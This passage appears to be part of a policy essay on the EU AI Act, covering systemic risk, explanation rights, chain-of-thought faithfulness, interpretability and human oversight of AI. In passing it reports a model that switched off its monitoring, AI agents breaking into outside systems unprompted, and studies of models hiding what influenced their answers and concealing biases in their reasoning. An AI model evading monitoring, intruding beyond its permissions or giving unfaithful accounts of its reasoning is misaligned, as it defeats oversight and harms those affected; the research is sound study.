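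A later post on the same forum, *The EU AI Act*, defends both sets of rules. Its author reduces most of the Act to two statements: anyone who uses AI for important decisions must make sure it works well enough, and anyone who builds a model that could cause serious harm must reduce the risk. The author thinks the high-risk rules, including human oversight, deserve their space in the Act because people have to use systems they don't fully understand. This is one person's view, but it shows that someone can care about frontier models without rejecting the rest of the Act.

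Other writers reject regulation by use, the basis of the high-risk rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and its dangers, argued that regulating use means checking what everyone does with everything. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, he predicted endless paperwork and eventually "universal surveillance". He argued that if the rules apply to the technology instead, the laboratory can deal with them and everyone else is free. Dean Ball, the policy writer behind Hyperdimensional, called this argument a serious misunderstanding.

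Mowshowitz's prediction is exaggerated as a description of the AI Act. The Act exempts private use and lists a limited number of high-risk uses, and most of the detailed duties fall on whoever sells the system. He has a better case when someone uses a general tool for a regulated purpose. For example, an authority would discover that a supermarket manager had pasted 600 CVs into an office chatbot only if it knew what people type into their chatbots or if somebody complained.

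Grimm objects in *Let Europeans use AI* that nobody can list the uses of AI in advance, just as nobody in 1882 could have listed the uses of electricity. He mentions a Polish doctor who built a platform in a week to help patients after they leave hospital, and says it might count as high-risk. The objection is a difficulty for the requirements on providers, which a doctor working alone could hardly meet. It is less of a problem for the explanation right. Hiring, lending and granting benefits were familiar decisions long before AI, and a person can ask for the reasons behind them without anyone having predicted which software would be involved.

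Not all critics of use-based rules prefer rules for models. The Carnegie Endowment also criticises model regulation, though it considers use-based regulation at least as burdensome because compliance costs discourage companies from adopting AI, which hurts developers too. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that frontier policy should target the organisations that build AI and whoever controls the data, computing power and models. The Code already does a little of this by specifying which company executives should be responsible for risk.

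### Large developers and present harms

Critics often argue that duties on developers protect companies that are already large. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that big firms can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules, while start-ups can't. a16z invests in AI start-ups, so it isn't neutral, but fixed compliance costs do place a greater burden on small companies.

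This objection is so far weak against the Article 55 duties. They apply only to companies that can afford an enormous training run, and firms that build on somebody else's model will almost never be among them. The Code also allows simpler compliance for smaller companies. The objection would become stronger if the threshold came to cover companies well behind the frontier, as the chairs feared.

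The large developers have not acted as if the rules favored them, either. While legislators were considering duties for models, Willison (2023) quoted Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, as saying that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". The Ada Lovelace Institute used the same comparison to argue the opposite. Meta refused to sign the Code. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the company would sign but warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe.

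There is better evidence that large companies influenced the content of the rules. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few US companies privileged access to the text while those companies lobbied to dilute it. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director who was responsible for fundamental rights, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a safety organisation. They thought companies were threatening not to sign the Code to gain leverage, and urged the Commission to make it generally valid whether or not companies signed it. The AI Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to do that.

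Caroli and Uuk also object that model providers had workshops to themselves, with no equivalent for civil society. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' association, acknowledged that the Code largely matches the industry's best practices. They cite this as proof that companies could comply. It also suggests that the leading companies didn't have to change much, which is a more convincing version of the charge than the one about start-ups.

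Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the other common charge, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm happening now. DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the US and the UK. Participants remained highly concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation, even after reading dramatic warnings about the long term. Mowshowitz cites the result in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* and concludes that the distraction claim is simply untrue.

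That goes further than the experiments allow. They measured what members of the public thought after reading a text, while critics are often more concerned about legislators' attention and funders' money, which, unlike concern, are limited. The drafting of the Code gives more direct but mixed evidence on legislation. The drafters removed discrimination from the required list and kept loss of control. But they did not replace discrimination with a catastrophic risk, and The Future Society was among the groups that protested.

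The largest setback for individual rights since then has been the postponement of the high-risk rules, which the safety community didn't ask for. In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies called for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. Caroli and Uuk told the Commission to resist, although they argued mainly about the model duties. A year later the EU postponed the high-risk rules but let the model duties go ahead.

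## Views that both sets of rules are needed, or that neither is enough

Most people who defend explanation rights or duties on model providers want to improve one set of rules and say little about the other. Some legal scholars think both are needed, because they address different questions about the same technology and each depends on information produced under the other. Some critics think neither is enough for superhuman systems, and want licences, limits on development or an international agreement.

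### A wider meaning of systemic risk

An applicant can learn from an explanation why one supermarket rejected her, but not what happens when thousands of employers rely on the same model. The laboratory's risk assessment could cover that, but Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act defines systemic risk too narrowly. Lilian Edwards had also warned in 2017, with Michael Veale, that a right to an explanation could give people a false impression of control.

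They borrow the idea of systemic risk from finance, where a risk is systemic if one failure can spread through connected institutions. A bank doesn't have to be unusually sophisticated to bring down others. For AI, they consider the scale of the harm, whether the harm to society exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it is reversible, and how far it could spread. A biased model that employers, lenders and online platforms all use could meet these criteria even if more capable models exist.

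The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On the broadest reading, producing text would itself be such a capability, so almost any large-scale harm from a chatbot could qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like this reading but reject it because the Act ties these capabilities to benchmarks and computation. They conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. False statements by chatbots may therefore fall outside the definition, because error rates tend to drop as models improve.

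The proposed solution is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models fall under Article 55. Legislators could still limit the duties by computation, benchmark results, release date or company size, but they would have to present this as a policy choice, without implying that other models are harmless. On its own, the change would do little about those other models, since nobody would have a new duty to address their risks. It would matter more for models already covered, because a developer could no longer set discrimination aside on the grounds that older models discriminate too.

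Hacker and colleagues think large-scale discrimination already counts as a systemic risk under the Act's present text, though this is the weakest part of their argument. They concede that studies of model size and bias give mixed results, so they argue partly that advanced models have more users, who also trust them more. But a cheap older model inside 10,000 hiring tools could do just as much damage. That is a good reason to change the definition, but it doesn't show that the risk is specific to advanced models, as the present definition requires.

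Some commentators don't want to treat every serious harm to an individual as a systemic risk. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, and they say even a case like this may not be a systemic risk if such cases remain exceptional. He would still need his own remedy, however good the developer's risk assessment was.

### Whether harm to rights can be weighed as risk

Combining the two sets of rules would also require a way to compare harms such as lost job interviews with a small chance of a pandemic. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) examine whether harm to fundamental rights fits that definition in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They write mainly about high-risk systems, but the difficulties they describe also arise for models.

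The probability of harm depends on what one counts as an event. If a hiring tool shortlists 9% of one group instead of 10%, the chance that it wrongs a given applicant from that group is only 1%, but among 20,000 such applicants it is practically certain to wrong somebody, and probably about 200 people. Both descriptions are correct, and a provider that wants a low risk rating will prefer the first, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A provider could also collect little data and then treat any harm it has not observed as having zero probability. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

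Severity is harder to assess, because nobody can sensibly put a value in euros on freedom of expression. The Commission said in 2021 that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues reply that one can still rank these effects, as judges do when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case.

Multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor, so they think the Act implies considering severity before probability. The Code does something similar by requiring every signatory to assess weapons risks and loss of control.

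But a joint system would need more than a ranking, which can show that losing a job is worse than losing an interview but not how many lost interviews are as bad as one lost job. The coarse scales that Gasiola and colleagues discuss, from low to very high, help only if somebody decides how far apart the steps are. Starting with severity could also hide discrimination at scale. If an assessor rates a single lost interview as minor, nobody may go on to count the other 199. To avoid this, the assessor would have to rate the whole pattern of lost interviews.

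### How complaints could lead to a review of the model

Existing proposals for connecting the rules mostly concern chatbots and online platforms. In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. In Rajapinta's *Digipalvelusäädös alkaa suitsia tekoälypalveluita* (2026), Erkki Mervaala wonders whether the Digital Services Act will do more to restrain AI than the AI Act. Under the AI Act's recitals, a company that builds a model into such a service is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if it complies with the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

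Hacker and colleagues think this presumption can work only with "reciprocal risk analysis". The platform would examine how the model changes its existing risks, and the assessment of the model would consider where people will encounter its output. Somebody would also have to look for dangers that arise only from combining the model and the platform. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a similar proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who wants the Commission's Digital Services Act team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

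These proposals would help regulators share what they know, but they give the rejected applicant no role. A link from her complaint to the supervision of the model might work like this:

1. She complains to the national market surveillance authority, which records the hiring tool and the model inside it. The supermarket may not know which model that is, so the software firm would have to disclose it.
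2. The authority receives 30 similar complaints in a year about employers whose tools all use the same model. That exceeds a limit set in advance, so it requests the results for all applicants, including those who didn't complain.
3. It combines the results. The 27,000 or so applicants needed to detect a one-point gap reliably would come from 45 vacancies with 600 applicants each.
4. If the gap appears in tools from several software firms, the model is a plausible cause. The authority alerts the AI Office, which asks the laboratory to test the model on pairs of CVs that differ only in the relevant characteristic. If the gap appears in only one firm's tool, the authority starts with that firm.

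The results could then go back to employers, who would have to take a known bias into account when they explain their decisions.

Complaints are the weak point. People complain when they know AI was involved and have time or a union's help, so 30 complaints may reflect the applicants more than the model. An absence of complaints proves even less, because nobody can detect a one-point gap from a single rejection. Complaints could therefore justify an investigation but not a conclusion, and regulators would still need random checks. Combining results could also mislead them if employers use very different criteria.

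Some of the necessary channels already exist. Affected people can complain to national authorities, and the Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may belong in the systemic-risk class. But the panel is new. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

A week earlier, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisers had published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They think traditional safeguards are no longer enough for AI, but they don't want to replace the Act. They recommend enforcing it to address both individual and systemic risks, and adapting regulation as the technology changes. They also want stronger testing and human oversight for uses of AI that are highly autonomous or difficult to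 reverse.

### Licences, a halt or an international agreement

Others think the Act is the wrong kind of law for the worst dangers. In the Norwegian opinion piece *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid og konkurranse*, Hauglid (2026) writes that relying on the AI Act to prevent an AI apocalypse is like expecting the rules for New Year's fireworks to prevent nuclear accidents. He would respond to the threat with cooperation and competition.

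The comparison fits the rules for hiring tools, which don't address catastrophic risk. It fits Article 55 less well, because the Code requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control. But developers still set their own risk limits and don't need anyone's permission to release a model.

Licensing would change that. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argued in 2024 that developers should have to justify high-risk AI before anyone deploys it. If legislators applied this idea to the laboratory whose model switched off its monitoring, the authority would decide how many unnoticed cases a year were tolerable, and the laboratory couldn't sell the model until it showed that it met the limit.

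However, the authority would have to rely on much the same tests that developers use now. If no test can show that a superhuman model is safe, the authority would have to either refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or carelessly approve models it couldn't judge. Licensing would have some benefit because it would take the decision away from a company that profits from release, but it wouldn't produce better evidence. Unless the licence covered training, a developer could also still build a dangerous model and use it internally.

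People who want to halt development argue from this lack of evidence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI through training and can't choose what goals it ends up with. Developers might not get a chance to correct their first mistake with an AI much more capable than people, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building one. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, signed a public statement that year calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. He evidently doesn't think the Code is enough for such systems.

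Similar worries have come from inside the companies. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that leading companies were moving too quickly towards systems that exceed human capabilities.

A limit on training computation has one advantage over licensing, which is that inspectors could count chips without judging a finished model. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of 32 times as much training after five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspect ever smaller data centres, while trusting that their rivals were doing the same.

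The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is more modest. Its 22 original signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents, much of which EU law already requires in some form. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

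Neither the US nor China signed, although their companies build most frontier models. Uuk notes that President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax" and that the US government opposes international regulation. Without those two countries, the signatories could set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the EU already does through the AI Act, but they couldn't stop US or Chinese companies from building them.

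### Lehtonen's reply that the Act can be updated

Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public fund that works on the country's future, shares much of the critics' alarm. In a 2026 blog post, which Uuk summarises, he says people may not grasp all the ways superhuman AI could affect them, just as a dog can't conceive of a firearm. He also thinks the approaching stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI encourage risk-taking. But he expects a risk-based law like Europe's to hold up best over time, because it gives governments tools to deal with dangers that the developers themselves describe. He wants the EU to implement the Act effectively, keep it up to date and promote international coordination.

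The Act's history partly supports him. The Commission's original proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025) found that these provisions significantly improved the Act's scope and its ability to remain useful as technology changes. The Commission can also raise or lower the computation threshold and add high-risk uses without a new law.

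The EU's changes to the finished Act are less encouraging. Aholainen points out in *Updates to the AI Act and Product Liability Directive* that the AI Omnibus left the Act's basic structure alone. Apart from one new ban, its main effect on protections was to delay them. But the Omnibus took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the EU can change the Act quickly when governments want to. Lehtonen's reply depends on governments wanting to strengthen the Act, even when that is expensive for European companies.

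Officials have so far mostly defended the law as it is. Borak (2026), in *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*, reports that Commissioner Virkkunen described the Act as a safeguard against hostile actors who exploit AI. That description doesn't address AI agents that break into outside systems without being told to, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Axel Voss, a legislator who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such rapid developments.

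Lehtonen's own comparison, that people are to superhuman AI as dogs are to people, is a problem for his reply. Legislators can update a law when they know what went wrong, which they usually learn from incidents. If the comparison holds, they might not recognise the danger in time or know which rule to change. His approach is therefore most convincing while failures are still small enough to learn from.

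## Whether people can get true and usable explanations from systems that outreason them

If legislators might not recognise the dangers of an AI far more capable than they are, a job applicant might not be able to follow its reasons for rejecting her. How much this weakens her right to an explanation depends on what she needs to know. She might be able to learn some facts about the decision without following the AI's reasoning, just as a chess player can find out that her opponent secretly used an engine without understanding the engine's moves.

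### Grounds, role and computation

An explanation can be about the grounds of a decision, the part the system played in it, or the computation inside the model. For the applicant who scored 58, the grounds might be her lack of supervisory experience, and the system's part was to rank her too low for anyone to read her application. The computation is the huge number of arithmetic steps that turned her CV into a score. Article 86 covers the grounds and the system's part, but not the computation.

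The system's role in a decision hardly gets harder to explain as models improve, because explaining it depends mostly on keeping records. If the supermarket switched to a far more capable model, its logs could still show that nobody opened the applications ranked below 40th. The role is harder to explain when a recruiter makes the final decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the applicant then also needs to understand how the recruiter used the model's recommendation. But this is also true when the recruiter uses a crude scoring tool.

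The computation does get harder to explain, because nobody can follow a large neural network step by step.

Whether people can learn the grounds for a decision depends on how the institution makes it. If it applies written rules, anyone can compare the explanation with the rules, and a more capable model should explain them better. If a model scores CVs using patterns it has learned, the grounds are whatever in the CV affected the score, and these probably become harder to find as models pick up subtler patterns.

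*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested the easier case by having 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of written rules, including those for US public housing, student aid and food assistance. One family had more than the permitted $100,000 in assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone ruled it out of public housing. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, mentioned only the assets. This explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

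More capable models did better. When several reasons applied, the frontier models cited enough of them for the family to act on the explanation successfully in 92% to 99% of cases. Even strong models often failed when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every applicable rule helped most of the weaker models. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct almost never exposed the failure, so a regulator would have to check whether acting on the explanation would work.

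### Attribution and counterfactuals

When there is no rulebook, people commonly use two methods to study how a model's output changes with its input. Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every €1,000 of income and two for every €1,000 of savings, and approves loans at 50 points. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and savings of €4,000 gets 38 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. SHAP, a popular version, starts from the average score, which is 52 points if the average applicant earns €40,000 and has saved €6,000. It then attributes −10 points to our applicant's income and −4 to her savings, which brings her to 38.

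A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would reverse the decision. To find one, the software alters the applicant's data, reruns the model, and keeps a version close to the original that the model approves. She needs 12 more points, so €6,000 more in savings or €12,000 more in income would be enough. Attribution identifies income as her main problem, though she may find it easier to save. Both results are correct, but a bank that reported only one could mislead her about what to do.

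The arithmetic is this neat only because the model is simple. In a complex model, the SHAP value for one input can depend on all the others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives an example from heart disease, in which the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older, but it would predict a lower one.

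Counterfactuals can mislead too. Someone whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000 will assume that $15,000 would also work, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is older. Either assumption may be false for a complex model, and she can't tell from the explanation whether they hold.

The paper's explanation cards would tell people where an explanation holds. In one example, which uses a model trained on German credit data, a loan applicant learns that she could get the loan by saving 100 marks, and that this remains true if she saves more, but not necessarily if she opens a current account or changes jobs. For SHAP, the card shows how far the prediction could actually move when one input changes, so a doctor can see when the SHAP values are uninformative.

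This puts the burden on the provider, who can run the extra tests. It also gives the applicant something to dispute, since she might reasonably ask why she should be refused a loan for opening a current account. But nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and they are designed for data in columns, such as age and savings. A language model that reads whole CVs doesn't use such columns, and it is unclear which other CVs would count as similar to an applicant's.

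Even a suspicious explanation doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who receives an attribution suggesting that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. That looks absurd, but the model could be wrong about larger loans and right about hers. The paper proves that standard methods, even combined with correct human intuitions, can show only that the model errs somewhere near her case.

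### What models leave out of their written reasoning

A language model can also give reasons in plain words. Many models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each new word depends partly on the words before it, so the answer can depend on these steps. But the model also processes the prompt directly, so something in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. The chain of thought is then not a faithful explanation, because it omits part of what produced the answer.

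In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

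Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The content of the hint mattered a lot:

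| Content of the hint | Share of changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Data tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 70% |
| The automated grader expects it | 78% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same cases by a second method gave an overall rate of 83%. The low rates at the top of the table are the most worrying for hiring, where a note that the store manager likes a candidate could influence a model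 much as the professor's opinion did.

The applicant would also probably never see the raw reasoning. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them only to choose an answer, so some of the gap may be due to brevity. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that information can be lost or distorted when somebody turns raw reasoning into a summary, and again when somebody turns the summary into an explanation for users. A letter from the supermarket would come after both steps.

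In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied the cases closest to our recruitment tool. They asked seven models to decide who should get job interviews, loans and university places, and gave each model pairs of applications that differed in one feature, such as the candidate's name or pronouns. They counted a bias as hidden if the model's reasoning mentioned that feature in at most 30% of the cases in which the decision changed.

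In hiring, five models had a hidden preference for women and five for candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In two versions of one application with identical finances, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one and said creditworthiness outweighed the debt in the other. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a reader can see the inconsistency only by comparing them.

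The direction of these biases may depend on how Arcuschin and colleagues altered the applications, and all seven models are now at least a year old. But the method should work on newer models, because it uses only their decisions and what they write. It requires thousands of paired applications, so a provider or regulator could run it, but an applicant couldn't.

Other evidence is more encouraging about larger models. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four letters through swaps between boxes, writing down the position after each swap. Xin then replaced one written step with a wrong one and checked whether the rest of the answer followed the mistake. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed it 16% to 18% of the time in the smallest models and 97% to 100% in the largest (14 billion parameters). Without written steps, even the largest models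 could only guess once there were four or more swaps.

So on tasks that need many steps in sequence, larger models may depend more on what they write. This doesn't contradict the hint experiments, because an answer can depend on every written step and still have another cause that the text omits. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as a pretext for leaving Einstein out of an answer. The insertions influenced the answers, but the models didn't disclose this. Xin's result is more relevant to a model working through a long software project than to one scoring a CV, a task it can do without writing any steps.

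### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own account by examining its internal activity. They train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether that activity contains certain information. Because the model may not use that information, they also alter the activity and check whether the output changes.

Li and colleagues used both techniques on a DeepSeek model that had analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Their probes could usually detect whether the model's reasoning included a step such as identifying a flaw. But classifiers that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may just have picked up what the model had read. Removing the internal pattern linked to identifying flaws changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is some evidence that the pattern affected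 the verdict, but it is far from a full explanation of how the model reached it.

A second study looked for the mechanism by which an authority's opinion changes a model's answers. Seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism, although comparing answers with and without the opinion clearly showed that it had an effect. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed it. Developers with better tools might do better on their own models. For now, someone who suspects that a name affects a hiring score will learn more by changing the name than by looking inside the model.

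### Whether explanations help people object

Even an accurate explanation can mislead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model's predictions about who would pass the US bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Some participants saw only basic information, while others also got accuracy figures, charts and profiles of similar candidates, all correct but useless for judging whether the model was fair. Nobody fully worked out how the model decided, but those with the most information agreed with it 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest.

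The experiment was small and deliberately extreme, but others suggest the same conclusion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. The text evidently persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience were somewhat better at telling the difference, switching 51% of the time when the suggestion was right and 37% when it was wrong.

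Explanations can help if the problem is visible in them. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people recognise unfairness when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy, a feature correlated with that characteristic. For example, years without paid work could be a proxy for sex.

Participants in these experiments were judging other people's cases. A rejected applicant has more reason than they did to look for mistakes, but she may not understand the explanation she gets. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites evidence that people are unsure how to interpret the output of methods such as SHAP, which suits developers better.

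A person challenging an algorithmic decision may need evidence about the system as well as an explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those with a result, people who had at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without access won 1 of 11. These figures don't show that access caused the wins because, as Stewart warns, strong cases are more likely to reach court and get access. Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, which is easier with a strong case.

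Stewart's proposed remedy is still attractive. It would let people rerun the system with altered inputs to see whether the result changes. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar, with a limited number of tries. The applicant could enter the 26 months she actually spent supervising staff instead of the eight the tool credited. If she then ranked in the top 40, she would have good evidence that she lost a chance because of the mistake. This requires no understanding of the model, so it should work however capable the model becomes. But language models can give different scores to the same CV, so she might need several runs of each version.

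### Why mathematics is different

The strongest reason for optimism comes from mathematics, where people can check results they could not have found. Finding the factors of 1,000,009 by hand is tedious, but one multiplication confirms that 293 × 3,413 is correct. Similarly, AI can now find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find, and mathematicians can check them line by line or with a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step. They still have to make sure that the stated theorem is the one they meant to prove, but they don't have to trust the AI or know how it found the proof.

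A valid proof stays valid even if the AI gives a false account of how it found it, but whether a hiring decision is lawful can depend on the real reasons for it. If a model marks a woman down because of her sex, a list of other plausible reasons doesn't make the rejection lawful. She needs to know what affected her score, and the model's written reasoning may omit that.

Hiring and credit decisions also have no correct answer to look up. As Freiesleben and colleagues explain, a bank wants to know whether an applicant would repay, and if it refuses her, nobody finds out. Even when the bank lends, a single default doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable, because someone with a 95% chance of repaying may lose her job and default.

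Knowing the correct answer isn't always enough to spot a wrong explanation, either. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the code, the correct answer and other models' security analyses, and asked whether the analyses were right. Together, the three models labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. No tool checks each step of an ordinary argument the way a proof assistant checks a formal proof.

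People can check parts of a hiring or credit decision, such as employment dates or the arithmetic of a points table. They can also check how much the result depends on arbitrary choices. Suppose a bank trains 100 models that perform equally well and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Either those 30 or the other 70 are wrong about what her data justify, so at least 30% of the models misjudge her. Freiesleben and colleagues think applicants should get this figure. It would make it harder for the bank to present its refusal as an objective result, though it wouldn't show that she deserved the loan. A supermarket can't train 100 frontier models, but it could try several models or reword its instructions.

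### Using only grounds that the institution can state

The law could avoid some of these difficulties by restricting how institutions decide. US credit law partly does this. A lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons, and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) interprets this as ruling out any model whose main factors nobody can isolate, and considers it a clear and workable standard for a narrow field.

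The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used to interpret the rule as barring lenders from claiming that their model was too complex to explain. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions more generally from January 2027.

However, the reasons a lender states may not be all the reasons it used. It could run an opaque model, calculate SHAP values, and report only the factors with the largest values. A stricter rule would require the lender to calculate its decision only from the reasons it states. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) favour systems that set out arguments for and against a result and rules for which argument prevails. A person can then challenge a particular argument or its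 priority. They acknowledge that researchers still have to test this approach in real courts.

The supermarket could use a simpler system, in which a frontier model extracts facts from each CV, such as months spent supervising staff, and a published points table turns them into a score. The applicant could check the facts and the arithmetic herself. Her name could affect the result only if it changed which facts the model extracted, and an auditor could test for that by swapping names. The points table could still be unfair, since it too could penalise years spent on care, but she could see this and argue about it.

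The employer would, however, lose any patterns the model has learned that nobody can put into a table. A superhuman model may owe much of its advantage to such patterns. In medical diagnosis, where later tests can show that the model was right, giving up that advantage could lead to deaths. In hiring, an employer would struggle to show that the advantage exists. The AI Act doesn't impose such a rule, but the case for one is much stronger for recruitment tools than for diagnostic ones.

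## Whether a person can oversee a system more capable than they are

If the supermarket uses a frontier model to score applicants without a published points table, the applicant depends more on the recruiter overseeing it. Under Article 14, the recruiter must be able to override its scores. This protects the applicant only if the recruiter overrides the scores that are wrong, and experiments suggest that people are often bad at this.

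### What people do with bad advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. If something goes wrong, that official gets the blame, although she neither built nor chose the algorithm. Green would require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight.

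Medical experiments support his claim about people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated and probably made far more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't show how often radiologists err in practice.

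Training doesn't fully protect people from an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the physicians with error-free advice, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Because both groups could use ChatGPT, the trial measured only the effect of bad advice, although the newsletter treats the difference as the effect of using AI.

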